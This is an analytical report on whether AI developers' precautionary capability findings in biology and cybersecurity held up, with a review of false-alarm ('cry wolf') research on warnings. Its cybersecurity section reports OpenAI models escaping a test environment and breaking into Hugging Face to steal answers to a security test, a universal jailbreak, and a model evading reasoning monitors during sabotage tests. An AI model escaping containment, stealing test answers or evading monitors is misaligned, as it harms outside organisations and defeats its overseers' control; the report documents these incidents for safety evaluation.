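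The bottom of this interval, 2.63, is just above the top of the laboratory trial's interval for a typical task, 2.62. The ratios measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues measured correct answers, which AI models are good at producing. The models often scored higher alone than the novices using them. In the laboratory, a novice had to recognise a wrong answer, choose the right materials and do the work by hand. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect information in one of the harder tasks, and that the AI group requested the right materials no more often than the internet group did.

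Which study should carry more weight depends on what stops novices from making a weapon. If they mainly lack knowledge and planning ability, the computer-based results are worrying, and Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason for their findings. If they mainly lack practical skill, the laboratory trial is the better guide. The capability thresholds concern what a person could make, so the laboratory trial comes closer to testing them, despite its low completion rates.

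Neither study isolates the effect of the models that the two companies had flagged. Participants in the laboratory study could switch freely between developers' models. GPT-5 became available to them only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and ChatGPT agent was not on the researchers' list of models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection, and only 11 per cent of their participants used it. Both papers came out about nine months after the Opus 4 finding, when Anthropic was releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Even a clear negative result would have been of limited use for the models then on sale, because stronger models might give help that weaker ones did not.

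### From "not determined" to a CB-1 judgement

Almost at once, Anthropic began to pay more attention to ASL-4, the stricter set of safeguards above ASL-3. It had to show that the model did not need them. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, for an updated version of Opus 4 released in August 2025, lists the biological tests for ruling out ASL-4 first in its contents and puts those for ASL-3 under the heading "additional".

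By the time of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, Anthropic had renamed the novice threshold CB-1. It wrote that its assessments were "consistent with" the model being able to give specific, actionable information that might save even experts substantial time. Anthropic applied protections it considered at least as strong as ASL-3, but did not say outright that the model had crossed the threshold. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use the more capable Claude Mythos 5 to make such weapons.

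The firmest wording came on 1 September 2026 with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers only to vetted users. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, is the same model with more safeguards. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model "has CB-1 capabilities" but not CB-2 capabilities.

Anthropic was more hesitant in the main text of the same document. It wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, and that the test results support the assessment that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" it. It also noted that the model is generally more capable than earlier ones, which it had "conservatively treated" as having CB-1 capabilities. Someone who read only the summary would think that Anthropic had ruled the capability in, but the main text is much closer to another precautionary finding.

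| Model | Anthropic's wording on the novice threshold | Scores on the two long virology tasks | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Could not rule it out | 0.83 and 0.72 | Uplift trial with a control group; expert testing |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | "Consistent with" giving specific, actionable help | 0.77 and 0.89 | None |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | "Has CB-1 capabilities" in the summary, "may cross" in the main text | 0.81 and 0.87 | Expert and non-expert testing; a planning exercise |

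The automated scores do not explain the change in wording. Mythos 5.1 scored above 0.80 on both virology tasks, but Opus 4 had already done so on one of them. The comparison is rough because Anthropic reported Opus 4's results from five attempts at each task and may have scored the later models differently. In May 2025 Anthropic used a score above 0.80 as its threshold for ruling the capability in, but in 2026 it called the same score a benchmark of "notable capability". Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology questions, against an expert average of about 0.22, but models were already beating the experts on this test before Opus 4.

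Anthropic plans to drop a third automated test, on getting past the screening of DNA orders, because it is increasingly concerned that good scores do not mean the designs would work. Epoch AI found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that models have quickly approached perfect scores on most of the public multiple-choice tests in this area.

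Expert testing of Mythos 5.1 provided some firmer support. Biology experts rated the model's uplift at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it gave specific information and saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated it 0. The experts also considered the plans they had drawn up with the model largely feasible.

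These ratings mostly show how the model helps people who already know the subject, while CB-1 concerns people with basic technical training. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, and that others carried the errors forward. Hong and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation for their novices' poor results. Anthropic also brought in non-experts, including science and engineering fellows from its own staff, but the results it described had no comparison group working without the model, whereas the 2025 trial had one despite its faults.

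The CB-1 judgement therefore rests partly on a chain of comparisons. Anthropic treated Opus 4 as though it might have the capability, each later flagship was more capable, and by September 2026 the company said that the latest one had it. These comparisons can make it much more likely that a model has the capability, but they cannot show which model first had it, or that any model does, unless someone establishes the capability in at least one of them.

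If Mythos 5.1 does have CB-1 capabilities, some model crossed the threshold by September 2026, and the Opus 4 finding was either correct or no more than about 15 months early. With a 24-month window like the one in the currency-crisis studies, the finding would count as a useful warning. With a six-month window, whether it counted would depend on which of the intervening models crossed first. Anthropic did not name a window in advance, and it has not said which model it thinks crossed first.

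### Why the findings stay open

Anthropic explained in the Opus 4.8 system card that it may analyse a model's possible crossing of a threshold in less detail when it already has the safeguards to keep the risk low, because the question is then "less load-bearing for our overall assessment of risk". It made the same point in the Mythos 5.1 card. Once the safeguards are in place, the company would release the model in much the same way whether or not it had the capability, so a better answer would not change the decision.

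Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8, for example, with no expert testing or uplift trials. It reasoned that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that it had found to be below CB-2. That argument is reasonable for CB-2, since a model no more capable than one below the threshold should also be below it. It doesn't help with CB-1, because Mythos Preview may have crossed that threshold, and a less capable model could be on either side of it.

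This makes sense as a way of managing risk. A large trial takes months, and experts' time is probably better spent on a threshold that could still change what the company does. The reasoning is weaker if the safeguards are burdensome, because a convincing negative result could have let Anthropic loosen them. Giving the question less attention also made the company less likely to learn whether the safeguards were needed.

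Outsiders also cannot work out how often "we cannot rule it out" was followed by proof that the model was dangerous, because the developer stopped looking for proof once it had acted. OpenAI's two findings from 2025 are equally hard to assess. The published trials barely tested GPT-5 and did not include ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI's own evidence on the agent compared it with earlier models and experts rather than with novices working alone.

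Settling whether the findings were correct would take another laboratory trial, with a recent model and either more participants or easier tasks. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.8 card that it was supporting further long-term studies of laboratory skills. If novices did no better with a model like Mythos 5.1 than with the internet alone, that would be strong evidence against every CB-1 finding from Claude Opus 4 onward.

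## Did later evidence bear out the cybersecurity findings?

OpenAI made two precautionary findings about hacking ability in 2026, and both have held up better than the biological ones. The first, on a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex, is still unresolved, but within six months other OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems without human guidance. OpenAI confirmed the second, on Astra, in less than a month.

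### Two models judged below High

A model reaches OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. OpenAI studied past incidents that had caused severe harm in these ways and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced ways of breaking in, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and doing so consistently enough to scale up the damage or escape notice.

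OpenAI chose a test for each skill. For breaking in, it used professional-level "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver attacks a practice system to retrieve hidden text. For consistency, it used CVE-Bench, a public set of web applications with real flaws. It used its own Cyber Range to test whether a model could carry out a whole operation in a simulated network.

In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025), OpenAI judged the model to be below High but expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". It repeated this forecast a month later when it assessed GPT-5.2-Codex in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). That model was stronger than its predecessors, but OpenAI thought it lacked the consistency that High required.

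OpenAI warned both times that excelling on all three tests was necessary for High but not sufficient, so the tests could rule out High but not confirm it. The puzzles covered isolated skills, and the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice an intruder and respond.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three on its release in February 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI had cleared GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High, but could not rule this out and would treat it as High. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left out this uncertainty in a post calling GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*).

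GPT-5.3-Codex improved most on the Cyber Range, where it passed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. On CVE-Bench, it scored 90 per cent, against 87 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap amounts to about three more successes in 102 attempts. It matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the puzzles.

A model passed a Cyber Range scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so the pass rate is a poor measure of consistency, which GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked. However, OpenAI reported that the new model was the first it had seen reliably handle a scenario involving unstable connections. The model still failed two of the hardest scenarios, including one that required it to evade active detection.

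The security company Irregular tested the model for OpenAI and found a much smaller jump. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86 per cent of attempts at single tasks in network security, 72 per cent of those in finding and exploiting flaws, and 53 per cent of those in evading detection. But it completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. It often started well, then lost track of what it was doing or failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong.

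Irregular judged GPT-5.3-Codex "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, and called the High rating a conservative posture. The comparison is imperfect because Irregular ran the new model with OpenAI's coding software and the older ones with different tools. Still, the results are evidence against the model having reached High by the first route, automating whole operations. They also suggest that if GPT-5.3-Codex did reach High, GPT-5.2-Codex may have reached it too without being rated High.

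The second route, automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws, had more support. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used GPT-5.3-Codex to find new bugs in real software. The system card does not give the number or severity of the bugs, or how much the government's specialists helped, so it is hard to tell how close the model came to automating the work.

OpenAI applied its High safeguards against misuse without waiting for proof. It monitored conversations for dangerous requests, withheld the interface that would let developers automate the model at scale, and asked people who often did high-risk security work to verify their identity. On deliberately difficult examples, only about 24 per cent of the model responses that the monitor flagged belonged to the restricted categories. In about ten hours, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a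 technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. The safeguards therefore burdened legitimate users needlessly if the finding was a false positive, and would have stopped only some of the harm if it was correct.

### The Midas Project's complaint

For High, OpenAI's framework also included safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work while the company uses it internally. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards and had thereby breached SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

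OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, that internal experts had confirmed this, and that the company was confident it had complied with the law.

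The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies choose their own safety plans and change them as needed. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the wording had always been clear.

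The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards had a second condition and, if so, who had to prove what. Neither argued that a precautionary High rating was less binding than a confirmed one. OpenAI required itself to rule out High hacking ability, but it assumed that the model lacked autonomy because it had seen no evidence of it. It conceded that it had no robust tests for autonomy. The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, praised OpenAI's caution about hacking but criticised its assumption about autonomy, arguing that either capability should count as present if the company can't rule it out.

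OpenAI was sensible to consider autonomy, because a model that can hack but soon loses track of a task is less likely to escape the company's control or sabotage its research over a long period. But OpenAI had only weak evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was such a model. Irregular had seen it lose track of what it was doing, while the US government's testers had seen it keep making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI was already monitoring internal use of the model, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would be inadequate if the safeguards were required.

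When a safeguard depends on two capabilities, a developer can make a precautionary finding about one and still avoid the safeguard by requiring proof of the other. A precautionary rule therefore has to cover every condition that triggers a safeguard. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the complaint did not produce a ruling on how to interpret the framework.

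### Real attacks and a possible miss

Other models soon provided evidence for the trend OpenAI had forecast. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations after the model had found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Those discoveries showed that AI models were becoming capable of the kind of work described in the second route to High, although they were not evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex itself. Anthropic's threshold system, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction, so a count of the year's threshold findings would leave it out.

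In July, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a security test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, describes how the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one, first escaped from a locked-down test environment through a previously unknown flaw. In a letter from several states to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that the company had failed to confirm that the environment was isolated.

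The breach is strong evidence that OpenAI's models had reached High by July. They had reportedly worked on their own for days and completed an operation against an outside company, although Hugging Face may not count as a "reasonably hardened" target. If the February finding was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, it was only about five months early, and would still count as a useful warning under the six-month window used earlier for the biological findings.

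Irregular's scenario test points the same way.

| Model | OpenAI's rating for cybersecurity | CyScenarioBench challenges solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High because OpenAI could not rule it out | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 9 of 10 |

The breach also raised the possibility that OpenAI had failed to recognize models that reached its higher threshold, Critical. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but several safety experts told Nolan that the models involved seemed to have met the definition of Critical. A model meets that definition if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Johnston thought that a plain reading put the models at Critical, but conceded that the part of the definition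 about flaws was vague. It covers flaws "of all severity levels", which might require more severe flaws than the ones the models had used. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models had reached the threshold.

Later tests give some support to OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber test, which uses real software and hardware, while Astra solved 86. In an OpenAI test modelled on parts of the company's own systems, GPT-5.6 Sol broke through one of 22 targets and Astra broke through ten. These results suggest a real gap between the two models. But they don't cover the unreleased model that also took part in the breach, so it remains unclear whether OpenAI missed a Critical model in July.

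The incident also strengthened the Midas Project's complaint about safeguards for models used inside the company. OpenAI later wrote that, according to tests it ran after the breach, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. Johnston pointed out that OpenAI had justified leaving out the internal safeguards in February by saying its model lacked long-range autonomy, which the models in the July breach clearly had.

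### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI issued its notice about Astra on 7 August, less than three weeks after disclosing the breach, and said that Astra had not been involved in the breach. It had reached its conclusion about the model the night before the notice, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. It promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra.

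Automated tests alone could not have settled whether the cybersecurity findings were right. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

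The most persuasive evidence came from a laboratory test in which OpenAI's own security experts had Astra attack real, widely used software. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the public release's protections. They asked Astra to try the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's access.

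Irregular's results were a little less clear-cut. Astra found serious flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Differences in set-up might explain some of this, since Astra had no access to the public internet in Irregular's tests, whereas OpenAI gave it web access and up to 64 helper agents.

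OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The laboratory attacks are strong evidence that the model could break into well-defended software without expert guidance. They are weaker evidence that it could do so across "many" critical systems, as one of the two definitions requires, because OpenAI described only two such targets in detail. OpenAI still had to use some judgement, but it had much more direct evidence than Anthropic had for its CB-1 judgement about Claude Mythos 5.1.

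The finding affected development as well as release. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the breach. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. It encrypted stored copies of Astra, monitored every use in which the model could operate software tools, and required the model to pass behavioural tests before staff could use it widely. The new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

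Under the framework, if a model reached Critical, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only the work that did not comply with its new controls. Because the company decides what meets the standard, outsiders could not easily check when it had met the conditions for resuming.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first notice, and at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The model completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write a demonstration attack under the normal safeguards, and 92 per cent with the special access that OpenAI planned to give defenders. The safeguards therefore depend heavily on OpenAI giving that access to the right people.

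They also depend on monitors that read the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions, but that its reasoning was harder to monitor. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

### Why biology takes longer

OpenAI's assessments of Astra differed between cybersecurity and biology. In cybersecurity, the company went from "cannot rule out" to a confirmed finding in 25 days. In biology, it was still treating its models as High as a precaution almost 14 months after first doing so with ChatGPT agent. It wrote that further laboratory studies with people might change that conclusion.

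Astra passed three of the four biological tests for High, but OpenAI thought that two of those three might have become too easy to be useful and was considering retiring them. One of the passes also depended on a cautious scoring rule. The model scored 63 per cent on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80 per cent threshold. OpenAI then counted every refusal as correct, in case the model could have answered, which raised the score to 90 per cent. This rule makes OpenAI less likely to miss a dangerous capability, but it can also make a model that refuses more questions look more dangerous even if it is no more capable than its predecessor.

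One successful attack was enough to show that Astra could break into a particular system, but measuring how much a model helps novices requires many people and a comparison group. Astra's attacks on the browser and the operating system took hours, while the novices in Active Site's trial spent weeks in a laboratory.

This advantage mostly helps confirm that a model has a capability. If Astra had failed to break into the browser after 41 hours, it might still have succeeded with more time or better tools, so a false positive in cybersecurity could also go unnoticed for a long time.

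The GPT-5.3-Codex finding is still unresolved because its successors' attacks showed that the warning was timely, but not what the February model could do. OpenAI has since retired two of the three tests behind the finding because they had become too easy for newer models. A more useful check would be to test GPT-5.3-Codex in a laboratory against several reasonably well-defended real targets, with the tools available in February 2026. If it broke into them without help, the finding was correct. Repeated failures would make it more likely that the finding was premature, and would also support OpenAI's decision to clear GPT-5.2-Codex.

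## Do people stop heeding warnings that keep proving false?

In laboratory experiments, people respond less to warnings that often prove false. Evidence from real emergencies is mixed. Two studies of American tornado warnings found more casualties or less protective action in places with more false alarms, but a larger survey found no such pattern. If this "cry wolf" effect greatly reduces the credibility of warnings, AI developers would have a reason to flag fewer models.

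### Experiments with alarms

An early series of experiments used the threat of an electric shock. In one version, described in *Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984), volunteers received three successive warnings over three minutes and could protect themselves at any point before the shock was due. Breznitz studied their fear as well as their actions, and used the term "false alarm effect" for people's weaker response to a threat after a false alarm.

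Breznitz found that most of the volunteers who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. People who act this early bear the burden of protecting themselves even when the threat never materializes. A developer that makes a precautionary finding accepts a similar burden.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss and colleagues (1995) interrupted 138 students during a demanding task with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. The students tended to respond to alarms about as often as the alarms were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching.

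Probability matching is less drastic than ignoring the alarm, but it can still be a serious mistake. Suppose an alarm is true one time in four. If ignoring a real emergency is more than three times as bad as answering a false alarm, people should answer every time. Someone who matches probabilities will answer only a quarter of the alarms and miss most of the emergencies.

People ignore fewer alarms when they can check them. In another set of experiments, most participants left many alarms unanswered when no more than half were true. They left far fewer unanswered once they could look up whether an alarm was valid, even when checking took more effort. Wiczorek and Meyer found that in risky situations, people using a system prone to false alarms checked more often both when it raised an alarm and when it did not. The false alarms may have made them doubt the system even when it raised no alarm.

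### Tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. About three in four warnings are false by this measure, so tornado warnings are a good test of whether people start to ignore warnings after repeated false alarms.

The strongest evidence that people stop heeding warnings after repeated false alarms comes from casualty records. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates, adjusting for other influences on casualties. A one-standard-deviation increase in the local false-alarm rate, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 per cent.

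These are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe what people did when they received a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. They asked what each person had done and compared the answers with their county's official false-alarm rate.

People in counties with higher false alarm rates were less likely to have taken protective action. In the survey's statistical model, a false alarm rate ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18 per cent lower odds of taking any such action. In a more detailed model, the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39 per cent lower.

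However, the respondents did not seem to know how common false alarms were. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, although the official rate was above 50 per cent in most of the areas. People who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to act than anyone else, once the researchers allowed for other factors.

It is unclear how a false-alarm rate that people had not noticed could affect their behaviour. It may do so indirectly, for instance by changing how neighbours or local broadcasters treat a warning. The result may also reflect some other difference between the counties. Each county had a single false-alarm rate, so the 804 respondents provided at most 17 different rates to compare. Only 11 per cent of the households in the sample took part, and Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" about the finding.

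A larger study did not reproduce that finding. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, questioned 4,162 people in twelve south-eastern states through four online surveys. On average, participants guessed that 39 per cent of warnings were false, but the true figure for their counties was about 87 per cent. Neither a county's actual false-alarm rate nor its number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action.

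Participants who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. Each extra percentage point in their estimate of the false alarm rate was associated with a rise of just under 1 per cent in the odds that they had acted. This may be because people who take shelter during a false alarm remember it better than people who do not.

The survey was large but poorly suited to detecting a cry-wolf effect. Nearly all participants lived in counties where most warnings were false, and about 30 per cent lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false. The survey therefore provides little evidence about how people would behave if most warnings were right. The false-alarm rates were also imprecise, because a typical county had about 13 warnings in the five years, so a single confirmed tornado would change its rate by about eight percentage points.

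Casualty records are the best evidence that false tornado alarms do some harm, because they don't depend on what people remember. The surveys make it unlikely that the harm comes from people keeping an accurate count of false alarms.

Efforts to reduce false alarms can also make warnings worse. After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the National Weather Service found that frequent sirens had left many residents complacent, and it began paying more attention to its false-alarm rate. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that rate fell from 73 per cent in 2011 to 70 per cent in 2015, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters detected fell from 75 to 58 per cent.

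One emergency manager told the newspaper that some of the missed storms may not have mattered much. But Lim and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ripberger and colleagues in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service. A forecaster who issues fewer warnings to protect the public's trust could therefore lose it by missing more tornadoes.

### Does it help to state the odds?

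Forecasters could instead keep the same warning threshold and tell people how likely the danger is. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested both approaches in a game with 354 students. Each student managed a road-maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 per cent.

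Most of the students received advice from a computer program. The researchers varied how likely freezing had to be before the program recommended salt. The roads would freeze on 18 of the 60 nights, and a student who always followed the advice would have had these results:

| Chance of freezing needed for a recommendation | Recommendations to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Money left at the end |
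|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 56 | 38 | 0 | $14,000 |
| 20 per cent | 45 | 29 | 2 | $15,000 |
| 30 per cent | 30 | 18 | 6 | $10,000 |
| 40 per cent | 15 | 8 | 11 | $0 |

The most profitable advice was wrong on 29 of the 45 nights (64 per cent) when it recommended salt. The students trusted the least cautious program most, although it missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Their average trust on a six-point scale was 2.8 for that program and 2.3 for the most cautious one. A developer that judged its thresholds by how much people trusted its warnings could therefore set them too high.

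Students followed the advice less closely at both extremes. Those who received the most false alarms also made worse decisions than those whose program used the 20 per cent threshold. LeClerc and Joslyn considered this the first controlled evidence of a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, but described the effect as moderate. They thought false alarms might be "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings (quoted in PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 2015).

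Part of the effect may have been a sensible reaction to uninformative advice. The most cautious program recommended salt on all 18 freezing nights, but also on 38 of the 42 other nights. It was therefore only about 1.1 times as likely to recommend salt on a freezing night as on any other, and a student who ignored it lost very little information. The experiment can't separate this reaction from annoyance at the program's frequent false alarms.

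Some students also saw the probability of freezing alongside the advice. They trusted the forecasts more, followed the advice more closely and made better decisions. Raising the program's threshold from 20 to 30 per cent removed 11 false alarms but had no significant effect on trust, compliance or decision quality. Showing the probability likely helps because people then have less reason to see a mild night as an error. If the forecast gives a 25 per cent chance of freezing, a mild night is the more likely outcome.

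Stating the odds can also lead people to take too few precautions. In an earlier version of the game, salting was worth the cost once the chance of freezing reached 17 per cent. When the chance was between 17 and 23 per cent, students who saw the figure salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast. They seem to have treated a chance of about one in five as too low to act on, even though the penalty was large enough to justify salting.

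It is often good to be open about a warning. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) recommends transparency to reduce scepticism and increase trust in both the message and its source. But the kind of information shared seems to matter. In a similar weather game, researchers found little evidence that explaining how the odds led to a recommendation could replace giving the odds themselves.

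### Disbelief, fatigue and nothing to do

People can ignore a repeated warning because they no longer believe the source, are worn out by the number of warnings, or have nothing useful to do in response. Better forecasts might restore belief in the source, but would do little for someone with no shelter to go to.

Loss of belief depends partly on why people think a warning was false, so the same false alarm could damage one person's trust but not another's. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, about 41 per cent described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35 per cent described a warning that nobody should have given, including a few who spoke of forecasters lying.

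Some false alarms give people better reason for distrust than others. Nautilus describes a woman in the town of Carnation who believed she was about to drown when a warning siren sounded for more than 40 minutes. A crew working on the system had accidentally set it off. Such an error shows a fault in the warning system, whereas a forecast that gives an event a 25 per cent chance can be sound even if the event doesn't happen.

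When Lim and colleagues asked people in the south-eastern surveys why they had not acted on a tornado alert, 1,341 said they did not think the storm was a threat, and only 459 said they did not believe the alert was accurate. Participants reported more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during the warning, and no significant change in anger. About 58 per cent expected to pay more attention to future warnings after a false alarm, although people are not always good at predicting what they will do.

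Fatigue comes from the volume of warnings, so it can set in even if most of them are true. In hospitals, this is called alarm fatigue. On a ward full of monitors, frequent alarms that need no action can make the important ones harder for a nurse to notice. The nurse may still trust the monitors but lack the attention to deal with every alarm.

Warning fatigue does not always grow as warnings accumulate. Bushfire CRC's *Psychological preparedness for bushfires* describes research by Brenda Mackie on Australians living in areas at risk of fire. Mackie found that warning fatigue reduced their attention to warnings, but that it was highest at the start of the fire season and then fell. If the number of recent warnings were the only cause, fatigue should have risen.

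The US national terrorism threat level is the clearest example of a warning that people could not act on. From 2002 to 2011, the government published the level on a scale of five colours. It never fell below yellow, the middle colour. People who learned that the level was yellow still did not know what the threat was or what to do differently that day.

De Vries, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz argue in *Underestimating terrorism threat* that terrorism alerts can lead the public to underestimate the risk of an attack. Their paper is theoretical, so it gives a reason to test for this effect but does not measure how common it is.

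In 2011 the government replaced the colour-coded levels with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which issues separate alerts, each with an expiry date. Under the old system, officials had to decide to lower the level, and anyone who did so risked blame if an attack followed. Under the new system, an alert lapses unless officials renew it, so they need a reason to keep it going. Anthropic's finding on Claude Opus 4 was closer to the old system in that it had no expiry date.

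### Which of these could affect AI findings?

People could stop believing precautionary findings about AI, but probably not in the way they do in experiments. Students in the road-salting game learned after every turn whether the advice had been right, and people usually know within an hour or so whether a tornado has come. Readers of a precautionary finding may never learn whether it was right. They cannot learn its false-alarm rate from experience, so they are more likely to judge whether the developer had good reason to worry.

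Specialists are fairly well placed to make that judgement. They can read a developer's test results, and some can test the model themselves, much as participants in the alarm experiments could check whether an alarm was valid. An official with less time might wrongly treat a year without an attack as proof that the warning was false.

Both kinds of reader would benefit from a probability. If a developer had estimated a 10 per cent chance that a model had a capability, a later study showing that the model was harmless would do little to discredit the developer. But some readers would dismiss a 10 per cent chance as small, even if it was high enough to justify the safeguards.

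Fatigue is a smaller concern for people who read AI findings, because findings are far rarer than hospital alarms. Someone who follows several companies might read a few in a busy month. Fatigue is a much greater risk for the people who review flags from a company's monitoring systems. On difficult test examples, OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex was right about as rarely as the least reliable alarms in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues, although a monitor should do better on ordinary conversations.

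Staff at a company that makes a precautionary finding should know how to respond, because the company's safety framework specifies what to do. They have to apply the safeguards whether or not they believe the model is dangerous. Their doubts could still affect the next assessment, when they decide how much evidence is enough to clear a model.

Outside the company, whether people keep heeding warnings depends on the danger. When OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached its Critical level for hacking, other companies could respond by fixing known flaws sooner and watching their networks more closely. Most people who read that a model might help a novice make a biological weapon have no comparable step to take. Officials could tighten the screening of DNA orders or fund better tests, but those measures would make as much sense after the first such finding as after the tenth. If officials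 have nothing new to do after later findings, they could reasonably stop reading the announcements even if they still believe them all.

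## Do AI thresholds mean less when most new models are flagged?

Outsiders learn less from a capability threshold once most leading models carry the same label, but the threshold can still make a developer build and maintain safeguards. This works as long as the developer can provide the safeguards on its own. At higher capability levels, the developer may also need other companies or governments to act, and then it has to persuade them.

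### What a shared label is worth

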